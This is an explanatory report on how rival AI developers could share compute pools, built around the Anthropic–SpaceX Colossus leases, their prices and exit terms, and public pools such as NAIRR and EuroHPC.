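# Governing Shared Compute Pools Among Rival AI Developers

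## What is a shared compute pool, and do rival AI developers have one?

A shared compute pool is computing capacity that two or more organisations use under agreed rules, regardless of who owns the machines. Scientists have shared supercomputers this way for decades. Sharing is harder for rival AI developers because compute is a main input to their competing products, and each developer might have to put its most valuable files on machines that a competitor owns or runs.

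The machines in a compute pool are accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI training and use require. A developer links thousands of them into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are in different places, although most AI clusters occupy one large data centre because communication over distance reduces efficiency. After training, the developer takes away a file of weights, the numbers that the model has learned, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

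Users submit work to a cluster as jobs. In a training job, the model processes a batch of data, the cluster adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve its performance, and the cycle repeats many times. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors that a training run can last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

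An evaluation job does not change the model's weights. A tester gives the model a set of tasks, records its answers or actions, and scores them. The tasks are mostly independent, so an evaluation can run on whatever accelerators are free and can stop and resume with little lost work. A large training job usually needs all its accelerators at once, on a fast network. Training and evaluation can still look alike from the outside, because in reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model also attempts tasks and receives scores, which are then used to update its weights. Clusters spend much of their remaining time on inference, which means running finished models for customers.

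Accelerators are easier to govern than most other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner can shut a user out of a machine and measure how much computing each user has had, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back. Accelerators are also rivalrous, meaning that an hour used by one member is unavailable to the others. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) therefore treats pooled compute as a commons and borrows the design principles of Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Several of her principles apply directly to compute pools. A lasting pool needs a clear boundary around the resource and its members, a match between what members put in and what they take out, a say for members in changing the rules, and monitors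 who answer to the members.

The comparison with Ostrom's resources has limits. Those resources are hard to fence off, but a data centre can keep outsiders out with doors and passwords, so problems are more likely to come from members than from strangers. A member might free-ride, for instance, by offering its machines only in quiet hours and asking for everyone else's in busy ones. AI developers also prefer to keep their work private, whereas farmers on the same canal can see each other's fields.

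### Who does what in a pool

In a pool, contributors supply machines, money or credits, and an operator runs the machines and enforces the access rules. Users submit jobs, and auditors check what ran and whether the others followed the rules. An outside organisation that does this checking or tests the models is called an assessor.

Different bodies fill most of these roles at the Scaling Inference Lab, a British testbed for new AI hardware. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, committed £50 million. CommonAI deploys the clusters, and start-ups will bring their technology to the lab. Kao Data (2026), the data-centre company that hosts the lab, did not name an auditor when it announced the arrangement.

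Large AI developers can hold several of these roles at once. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing capacity to Anthropic while also being its investors, competitors and customers. In pool terms, Google is the contributor and operator of machines that run Anthropic's jobs, and it is also a user of its own machines for its competing Gemini models. These combinations create conflicts of interest, because an operator that is also a user can put its own jobs at the front of the queue, and an auditor that is also a rival can learn from what it inspects.

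### Four ways to share 10,000 accelerators

Suppose three rival developers, A, B and C, contribute 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 identical accelerators to a pool of 10,000. Their shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the pool provides 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. What each member can do with its share depends on how they organise the sharing.

Under leased access, one company rents capacity that another owns. C might rent 1,000 extra accelerators from A, and A would keep the machines and much of the power over the contract. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis. xAI, which develops the rival Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, says the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

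Partitioned access divides the pool into parts, each reserved for one member. A, B and C would share a building, a power supply and perhaps some staff, but each would have its own accelerators, which the others couldn't access. Among frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, the most likely example is SpaceX's newer site, Colossus 2. SpaceX told investors that Anthropic's lease extends to that site and earns money from otherwise idle capacity, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). This implies that the two companies' machines are separated, though the article doesn't say which machines each company uses.

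Under federated access, each contributor keeps its own machines and rules, and accepts outside jobs through a common interface. C could send a job to A, and A could turn it down. The US National AI Research Resource works roughly this way. Agencies and companies offer time on their own systems to researchers who apply through one programme.

In a jointly owned pool, the members own all the machines together under one set of rules. EuroHPC, through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers, is a public example. Joint owners must decide how to allocate votes, which members can avoid under the other arrangements. If votes are proportional to accelerators, A can decide every question with its 60 per cent. If each member has one vote, B and C can overrule A with only 40 per cent of the machines between them.

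Strict partitions keep members from interrupting each other's work, but also from borrowing idle machines to finish jobs sooner. Suppose C wants to run an evaluation that needs 240,000 accelerator-hours. The job would take ten days on C's own 1,000 accelerators, but one day on the whole pool if the work divides cleanly. C would then have borrowed 216,000 accelerator-hours from A and B, which it could repay by lending out all its machines for the next nine days. C would get its result nine days early without anyone buying more chips. But A and B would each lose a day's use of their machines, and if A was in the middle of a training run, the interruption may set it back by more than the returned hours make up for.

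### Why rivals might pool

Some AI developers run short of compute while others have capacity to spare. Before its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic was struggling to meet demand from software developers and had capped their use, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported. On the day it announced the deal, it promised to lift its five-hour caps for most paid subscribers. SpaceX had spare machines. A pool would make such transfers routine and save members from negotiating each one. The case for a pool is weaker when every member is short at the same time, and for a company that can buy the compute it needs. Financial Express reports that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure.

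Few assessors, by contrast, can buy computing power at all. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in *Compute Cluster* that it offers researchers free time on a cluster of 80 A100 GPUs because many people outside industry cannot afford to run large models. Colossus 1 has some 2,750 times as many GPUs, many of them newer. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some people planning an industry standards body doubt that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, has the resources for increasingly complex tests.

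Assessors lack access to models as well as chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists providing compute and giving outsiders access to models as separate unsolved problems. If A, B and C set aside 500 accelerators for assessors but supplied no models to test, the assessors could use the accelerators for their own research but would still be unable to examine the members' work.

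Pooling could also make results easier to compare. If A tests its model for a week on 2,000 accelerators and C tests its own for a day on 50, a gap between the scores may reflect the amount of testing as much as the models. A common operator could give each model the same hardware, time and software. The Scaling Inference Lab is meant to do something similar for hardware, by giving start-ups a neutral place to measure their technology against commercial systems. The lab is new, with all five clusters due to be running by early 2027, and Kao Data's announcement lists no frontier developer among the lab's partners.

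In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each company would access the other's models through an API, the interface that paying customers use, and would keep none of the data. A pool could take this mutual checking further, because its operator would see how much computing each member's jobs use. One policy option that Sastry and colleagues describe is a form of multiparty control, in which no party could decide alone to go ahead with a risky training run. They present it as an illustration and disagree among themselves about which of their options are desirable.

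It is uncertain how much a rival could learn from usage records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log the type and GPU-hours of every workload and publish totals, so that outsiders could verify that computing had shifted away from research that makes models more capable. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and they estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. In the pool of 10,000 accelerators, that error would be 600, more than half of what C contributed.

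### Why they hold back

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, since developers limit what they share even with outside assessors. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A company that withholds its model architecture from invited assessors will want strong guarantees before it runs that model on a competitor's machines.

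A member also comes to depend on the others. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel a lease between them on 90 days' notice once its initial fixed period ends, in January or March 2027. A training run can last months, so notice given early in a run could leave a developer looking for new machines before the run has finished. In the three-member pool, the others depend most on A, whose withdrawal would remove 6,000 of the 10,000 accelerators, and least on C, whose withdrawal would remove 1,000.

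Even a member that stays connected may lose its place in the queue. Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud providers, which build competing models, could favour their own products in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning isn't evidence that any provider has done this, but it shows that a leading developer sees priority as a business risk. A jointly run pool would need a rule for priority, since A owns exactly the machines it would need to finish its own urgent job and will ask why it should wait for C.

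### The nearest existing arrangements

News searches in early December 2026 found no compute pool that frontier developers run jointly, though companies could be sharing machines under private contracts. The commitments that the developers have announced together concern other matters. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met US officials to carry out a White House accord on AI. They agreed to external auditors, internal controls and board committees to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a declaration supporting some independent testing and common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign.

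The SpaceX lease comes closest to a shared pool in hardware, since one frontier developer's models run in another's data centre. But it is between one landlord and one tenant, with no common rules for a wider membership. The public pools have such rules but serve mainly researchers. In the cross-testing that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, rivals would test each other's models, but each model would stay on the machines where its owner already runs it.

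Some developers now share an assessor. METR works inside Anthropic, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements to evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards. The assessors work within OpenAI's internal systems, as METR's staff do within Anthropic's, so METR may take its methods from one company to the other while the companies' machines and models stay separate.

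A pool built by the developers themselves remains a proposal. Sastry and colleagues include a joint AI megaproject among their policy options. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI may offer a smaller opportunity to share compute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 reports that its planners had not decided in September whether it would run tests itself. If it does, it will need computers to run them on.

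## What happens when a developer runs on a rival's machines?

The price and exit terms of Anthropic's leases from SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), are on record because both companies had to describe the leases to investors before selling shares to the public in 2026. Much less is public about how the machines run from day to day.

### How the leases grew

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. It expected to gain access to more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. The chips are a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, and Anthropic planned to use them to serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026),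 so the work was mainly inference, at least at first. The research organisation Epoch AI independently estimates that the site has 340 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s, which roughly fits the announcement.

Two weeks later the deal grew to include a second site. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reported that Tom Brown of Anthropic wrote on 20 May that the company would scale up on GB200s in Colossus 2 throughout June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus filed on 3 June, put the combined total at about 325,000 GPUs. If that total includes all of Colossus 1, roughly 100,000 of the GPUs are in Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. The full fee works out at about $3,850 per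 GPU per month, or a little over $5 an hour, although it also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking.

By October the price was two and a half times as high. Anthropic's registration statement, or S-1, put the commitment at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026. The passage gives no new GPU count, so the increase may reflect more machines, newer ones or higher prices.

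### What the landlord can still see

A developer that leases a whole facility shares it with no other tenants. If Anthropic uses every machine at Colossus 1, no other company's job can share a chip with Claude or wait in the same queue. Anthropic then doesn't have to worry about another tenant spying on it through shared hardware, or about a Grok job displacing one of its own.

SpaceX is still the landlord, however. It calls the contracts cloud services agreements and supplies storage and networking along with the GPUs, which suggests that Anthropic is buying a working service rather than just a building and chips. SpaceX's published terms don't specify who administers the servers, who may enter the data halls or what records SpaceX keeps.

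A data center's owner can learn something about a tenant without opening a server. Power use rises when the chips are busy, and network traffic differs between answering customers all day and training a model. Such facts, which describe a job without revealing its content, are called workload metadata. SpaceX also knows how much capacity its rival has bought from it and when each batch arrives. Outsiders can see some of this too. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of Colossus 1 that records details such as disconnected chillers and the cables running from a new substation.

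Anthropic has more to lose if its weights are copied, and the machines that serve Claude to subscribers must hold a copy of them. Under the agreements, Anthropic keeps ownership and intellectual property rights in its content, models and related data. Those rights would give it a legal claim if SpaceX copied anything, but they wouldn't prevent the copying. That would take technical measures, such as chips that keep data encrypted while processing it, and SpaceX's summary of the terms doesn't mention any.

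SpaceX has wanted data from a tenant before. In April 2026 it agreed to supply GPU capacity to Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and took an option to buy the company. SpaceX told investors it expected access to Cursor's data, including programmers' prompts and software design decisions, to improve Grok. Anthropic's ownership terms suggest that SpaceX would not get similar access to Anthropic's data. But the Cursor deal shows that a tenant's data can be useful to a landlord that trains its own models, so a tenant in Anthropic's position would want protection beyond a promise.

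Colossus 2 is a harder case than Colossus 1 because SpaceX was training Grok 5 there while it leased some of the capacity to Anthropic. Even if each company has its own machines, SpaceX would have to decide whether to cut its own job or Anthropic's first if the power ran short.

### When either side can leave

The exit terms changed along with the price. In the first public version of its prospectus, which Willison (2026) excerpted on 20 May, SpaceX said either party could terminate on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. Elon Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, and described a "180-day lease" with mutual cancellation on 90 days' notice. SpaceX soon amended the prospectus to add an initial three-month period, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to roughly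 the 180 days Musk had mentioned.

Under the June terms, either company could have given notice from about August and left by early November. The October terms moved the earliest notice date to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, according to the passage of Anthropic's S-1 quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic gave the months but not the days, so the earliest end date falls between early April and early May for the first agreement, and between the end of May and the end of June for the second.

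The firm commitment is therefore much smaller than $120.5 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $21.7 billion for the seven months from December 2026 to June 2027, less than a fifth of the maximum. It also pays for the capacity it received earlier, but most of the $120.5 billion depends on both companies choosing to continue.

On 11 November an account on X shared a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would not extend beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Infobae reports that Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite to happen. Anthropic had amended its prospectus the day before and left the exit terms unchanged.

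In a letter that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that either party could use the 90-day exit "without adverse contractual consequences". By contrast, if SpaceX had terminated its option to buy Cursor, it would have owed the company a $1.5 billion termination fee and another $8.5 billion under their compute agreement. Such a fee protects the weaker party better than a notice period does, because it provides both time and money to find new machines.

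### Who needs whom

The 90-day clause gives both companies the same right, but it is worth more to whichever can replace the other more easily.

SpaceX has its own use for the machines. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short lease "because we might need the compute back", Stocktwits reports. In its June prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity at the time for its own models and for Anthropic, but that it could move the capacity to its own projects if needed. If a future Grok needs more compute than SpaceX has planned for, the chips Anthropic is using will be the closest at hand.

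SpaceX also told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because frontier computing is scarce. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX was responding to SEC staff, who had asked whether it had considered filing the agreements as exhibits. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, so SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on this tenant.

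SpaceX's accounts suggest that it depends a good deal on Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026, before the lease began, SpaceX's AI segment brought in $818 million of revenue and lost $2.47 billion from operations. Anthropic's original fee is $3.75 billion a quarter. In the third quarter, a single unnamed customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. IBTimes UK cites a report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the customer is Anthropic. SpaceX may be right that others would take the machines, but it would have to find customers for more than $3 billion of capacity a month.

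Anthropic would find it hard to replace SpaceX quickly. It spent $5.6 billion on computing capacity from all suppliers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infobae. Its rent to SpaceX alone will be about $9.3 billion a quarter at full delivery, and may be far above that second-quarter total by the end of the year.

Anthropic has alternatives. According to the trade publication Capacity, when it signed the first SpaceX deal it already had agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another five. Nearly one gigawatt of the Amazon capacity was due by the end of 2026, and the Google and Broadcom capacity was to start in 2027. Anthropic has since agreed to spend up to $86 billion on renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Under a plan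 called Anthropic Direct, it also leases chips itself and places them in facilities that contractors run on its behalf, which avoids relying on a host that sells a competing model.

The timing of replacement capacity matters as much as its size. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data centre online, and reports that it opened the first cluster at Colossus in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91. Even at SpaceX's best pace, a tenant that started building on the day it received notice would narrowly miss the deadline, so Anthropic would have to move its work to sites already running or about to open. Amazon's gigawatt might be ready in time, but capacity that Google delivers late in 2027 would come too late if SpaceX gave notice in January.

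The effect of losing access also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic can spread inference over many sites, so losing Colossus would probably mean slower service and tighter limits for subscribers. HotHardware reports that after the May deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped lowering them at peak hours. It could reverse both changes if it lost the machines. A large training run would be harder to move than inference.

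Suppose in February SpaceX threatens to give notice unless Anthropic pays 20 per cent more, an extra $620 million a month at the full rate. If Anthropic refuses and all the machines stand empty for a month, SpaceX loses $3.1 billion, which would take five months of the extra rent to recover. The threat works only if Anthropic has nowhere else to go or SpaceX can fill the machines almost at once, with another tenant or with Grok. Anthropic could make a similar threat to get a lower price, and it would be more convincing after its 2027 capacity arrives.

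### A right to take the machines back if Claude does harm?

Reports of the deal describe an unusual condition that would let SpaceX reclaim the capacity if Claude harms humanity, but neither company's published account of the exit terms includes it. In its June prospectus, SpaceX describes the fee, the notice period, the tenant's ownership of its models and the option to reallocate capacity, but no condition about harm. The cancellation sentence in Anthropic's S-1 covers only the fixed periods and the 90 days. The condition could still be in the contracts, which SpaceX argued it did not have to file in full. For now, it is best treated as a reported claim. Musk's documented reason for wanting the machines back is that SpaceX might need them.

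If the condition is only a statement of intent, SpaceX would have to wait until the fixed period ended and then give 90 days' notice, which it can do for any reason. If the contract includes the condition, SpaceX could act sooner, perhaps immediately, which would make the fixed periods much less valuable to Anthropic.

Someone would also have to decide whether Claude had harmed humanity, and the published terms don't specify who. If SpaceX decided, a competitor would be judging Anthropic's safety, and it would gain 325,000 or more GPUs by finding harm. Musk would strongly influence the decision, since he runs SpaceX and expected to hold about 82 per cent of its votes after the share sale. His opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. In February 2026 he called its AI "misanthropic and evil". By May he had spent time with its senior staff and, as HotHardware reports, wrote that everyone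 he met "cared a great deal about doing the right thing".

Even a neutral judge would find the standard hard to apply. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and had succeeded in a few cases. SpaceX could argue that Claude caused that harm, and Anthropic could answer that criminals misused a general tool and that Anthropic caught them.

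Most of Anthropic's contracts with the large cloud companies allow cancellation only for a serious breach that the party at fault has failed to correct, according to Infobae. A harm clause could work similarly, with a written definition of the breach, time to fix it and an outside arbitrator. The members of a shared pool would need to settle the same points before giving anyone the power to stop a risky job.

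### Google as a tenant, and cloud companies as landlords

Google also rents machines from SpaceX. Parsewise's *A Story in Numbers*, an unofficial analysis of SpaceX's share offering, puts the lease at $920 million a month and about $30 billion in total. It describes neither Google's deal nor Anthropic's as a locked-in annual contract. The Google figures are less well sourced than Anthropic's, which appear in the companies' own filings.

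Google is probably in a stronger position than Anthropic. It designs its own accelerators and runs its own data centres, so it would still have its main machines if it lost its lease with SpaceX. It also owns about 5 per cent of SpaceX, a stake that Parsewise values at around $85 billion. But Google competes with SpaceX to supply computing capacity. In October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to one million of its TPUs, having already invested about $3 billion in the company, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). Google also develops models that compete with those of both companies.

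The older cloud deals exchange the risk of eviction for the risk of paying for machines that Anthropic no longer needs.

| Landlord and tenant | Reported commitment | Early exit | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice after January and March 2027 | SpaceX develops Grok |
| SpaceX and Google | About $30 billion | Possible, according to Parsewise | Google owns part of SpaceX and develops Gemini |
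| Google and Anthropic | $111 billion | Mostly only for an uncorrected serious breach | Google owns part of Anthropic and develops Gemini |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Mostly only for an uncorrected serious breach | Amazon owns part of Anthropic and competes with it |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | $31 billion | Mostly only for an uncorrected serious breach | Microsoft owns part of Anthropic and competes with it |

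Anthropic owes the cloud companies this money "regardless of actual usage", in words quoted by thezvi. Its commitments of this kind, to all suppliers of chips and servers, come to at least $417 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could leave SpaceX within months but would have to go on paying Amazon for years. A long lease does, however, protect Anthropic if the supplier wants its machines back.

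It also seems to have matched contract length to the kind of work, though perhaps not deliberately. In October 2025 it called Amazon its "primary training partner", Observer reports, so training, which is harder to interrupt, was mainly with a supplier whose current contract runs for a decade. The first use the developer announced for the SpaceX machines was serving subscribers.

Google and Amazon have little control over Anthropic through their shares, since both hold a class without ordinary voting rights, according to thezvi. The shares do give them a reason to treat Anthropic well, because they gain when it grows. But a shareholder with a competing model can earn more by selling its own product, which is why Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies might favour their own models. Google and Amazon also resell Claude, so they could hurt Anthropic without interfering with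 the machines it runs on, for example by showing Gemini first to a customer who is choosing a model.

A long contract only partly protects against this. It can oblige Google to deliver a certain number of chips, but unless it also covers priority, Google may still decide who gets the newest chips first or whose faults its engineers repair first. Switching is also harder when the supplier designs the chips. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda all rent out Nvidia chips, so a customer can move between them more easily, whereas software that Anthropic has tuned for Google's TPUs needs more work before it runs well elsewhere. Anthropic spreads its work over several kinds of chip, which limits the damage any one supplier can do.

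As a customer, SpaceX has the same worry. It rents some of its AI computing from cloud companies under multi-year contracts that it can't cancel. In the risk factors of its prospectus, SpaceX warned that its suppliers also serve its competitors and might give them priority, raise prices at short notice or delay deliveries. It added that losing a cloud provider could force it to redesign its products to run on another one.

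## How do existing pools let each contributor keep its own access rules?

Anthropic and SpaceX negotiated their leases directly. A pool with dozens of contributors can't bargain over every loan, so its members need standing rules about who can use what. Public research computing offers three working examples. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) relies on contributions from agencies and companies, while EuroHPC divides the time on its supercomputers among the governments that pay for them. The Open Science Grid (OSG), a consortium founded in 2004, lets universities and laboratories run each other's jobs on machines they still own.

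| | NAIRR | EuroHPC | Open Science Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | Each agency, university or company | The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, sometimes with partners | Each member institution |
| Who may apply | US-based researchers and teachers, and some small businesses | Researchers, public bodies and companies in participating countries | Researchers in member groups, and other US academics for spare capacity |
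| Who approves | Peer reviewers, then a committee of all the providers | The Joint Undertaking for the Union's share, each state for its own | Each site, automatically, under its own policy |
| What users disclose | A short proposal, a public abstract and open results | A proposal and, for free research access, published results | Their identity, their project and what each job needs |
| Who can withdraw capacity | Providers, whose pledges are voluntary | No single funder, while the Joint Undertaking owns the machine | Each site, without notice |

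### Donated capacity in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. NSF planned it as a two-year proof of concept, and eleven federal agencies and 25 private partners contributed, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*.

The pilot has run longer than planned. In September 2026 NSF said that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, and announced an operations centre to turn it into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and they will run the application portal and coordinate the providers. NAIRR still had no permanent status that month, although a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to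 MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

NAIRR is small by commercial standards. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimates that its computing power equals roughly 5,000 H100 GPUs. Colossus 1 has over 40 times that many GPUs.

Many of the contributing companies compete with each other in cloud computing, model development, or both. NSF lists what each of them pledged during the pilot.

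| Company | What it pledged | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to models | None by subject in the original pledge |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud | None by subject |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects | None by subject |
| Google | Licences for its Colab notebooks, plus Kaggle and Data Commons resources | Joint work on competitions and on attacking models to find their flaws |
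| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | The licence terms of each model |

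The model developers gave less than the cloud and chip companies and attached narrower conditions. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of training slides for applicants, includes a sample request for a year's use of an OpenAI model, costing $16,000. OpenAI's $1 million would cover about 60 requests of that size. Microsoft also became more selective in a later offer of up to $3.5 million in Azure credits. It limited the credits to drug discovery, new materials and chip design, and to projects running from October 2025 to June 2026, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.

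Companies can contribute to NAIRR without running their work on a competitor's machines. Anthropic gives researchers access to Claude through an API, so they can query the model without receiving its weights. A researcher who also has Azure credits deals with Microsoft separately. NAIRR can include rivals mainly because it keeps their contributions separate.

### Getting through the NAIRR queue

Suppose a university researcher wants 5,000 GPU-hours and some OpenAI credits from the NAIRR Pilot to study how attackers can trick language models. She writes a proposal of up to three pages, explaining her method and how she calculated the amounts. At least two reviewers check whether the project is feasible, whether it needs the resources and whether the team can use them soon. Her proposal then goes to a matching committee with a representative from every provider (Dahan, Michael and colleagues,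 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). The committee can change the amount or offer her a different machine. She should hear within three months, and setting up her account then takes another one to three weeks.

Each contributor's own conditions apply at the matching stage. Her topic fits OpenAI's original pledge but not Anthropic's, which covered climate research. The common eligibility rule admits researchers at US institutions, including start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, but individual resources can have stricter rules, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Some federal sites, for example, need to know the citizenship of everyone who will have an account.

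In its first call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several participating sites would read the proposals. It also required all results to be open and publishable. Researchers who expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to approach a suitable provider directly. The programme posts each project's title, abstract and lead researcher's name online. A separate strand, NAIRR Secure, explores ways to work with controlled data such as medical records.

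Even in this open setting, some applicants may not want companies to see their plans. According to Dahan and colleagues, researchers who request only government-funded resources can ask the programme to hide their proposals from its non-government partners. Applicants who want a company's credits can't, because the company's representative helps match applicants with resources.

Donated capacity can also become unavailable. In their September 2025 slides, Michael and Middelkoop listed six cloud providers. Three of them, Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, were "On Pause" and unavailable for new work. The same three were still paused in January 2026. Neither set of slides includes the reason or who made the decision. The pledges may have run out, since Argonne Leadership Computing Facility had warned that resources might leave the pilot once their providers had committed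 all the donated capacity to projects.

The size of a gift can be misleading for this reason. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. That would keep 114 GPUs busy for a year, but the imaginary pool of 10,000 accelerators would use it up in just over four days. A pool that rivals depended on would need a continuing supply and rules for how long each member had to provide it.

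### Time in proportion to money in Europe

EuroHPC gives its funders a firmer claim. Its legal body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, brings together the European Union, participating states and private associations. Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 and its later amendments set the rules for EuroHPC's machines.

Under the regulation, the Joint Undertaking owns the largest supercomputers, and a host, usually a national computing centre, runs each one. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and operating such a machine, and the host country and any partner countries pay the rest. Each funder receives computing time in proportion to what it paid.

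Suppose a machine costs €400 million over its lifetime, of which the Union pays €200 million, the host country €120 million and two partner countries €40 million each. The Union gets 50 per cent of the time, the host 30 per cent and each partner 10 per cent. A partner can't enlarge its share by claiming that its research matters more, but a fixed share doesn't determine whose job runs first in a busy week.

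Each funder also decides who uses its share of the computing time. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking allocates half of the capacity, and Finland and its partner countries allocate the other half. A Danish researcher who wants time on LUMI can apply to Denmark's national body for part of the Danish share or to the Joint Undertaking for part of the EU share, and the two bodies can use different criteria.

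LUMI's funders divide computing hours instead of chips, which avoids one drawback of strict partitions. A country with a 10 per cent share can let a project use much more than a tenth of the processors for a short time and use less later.

According to Nagar and Eaves, companies can join EuroHPC's free research programme if they commit to publishing their results. Companies that want to keep their results private can instead pay market prices for commercial use, which the regulation also provides for. The Joint Undertaking can sell no more than 20 per cent of the Union's time on each machine this way, which preserves most of that time for research and innovation with a public purpose. If the Union holds half of the total time, commercial customers can get at most 10 per cent of the machine from its share.

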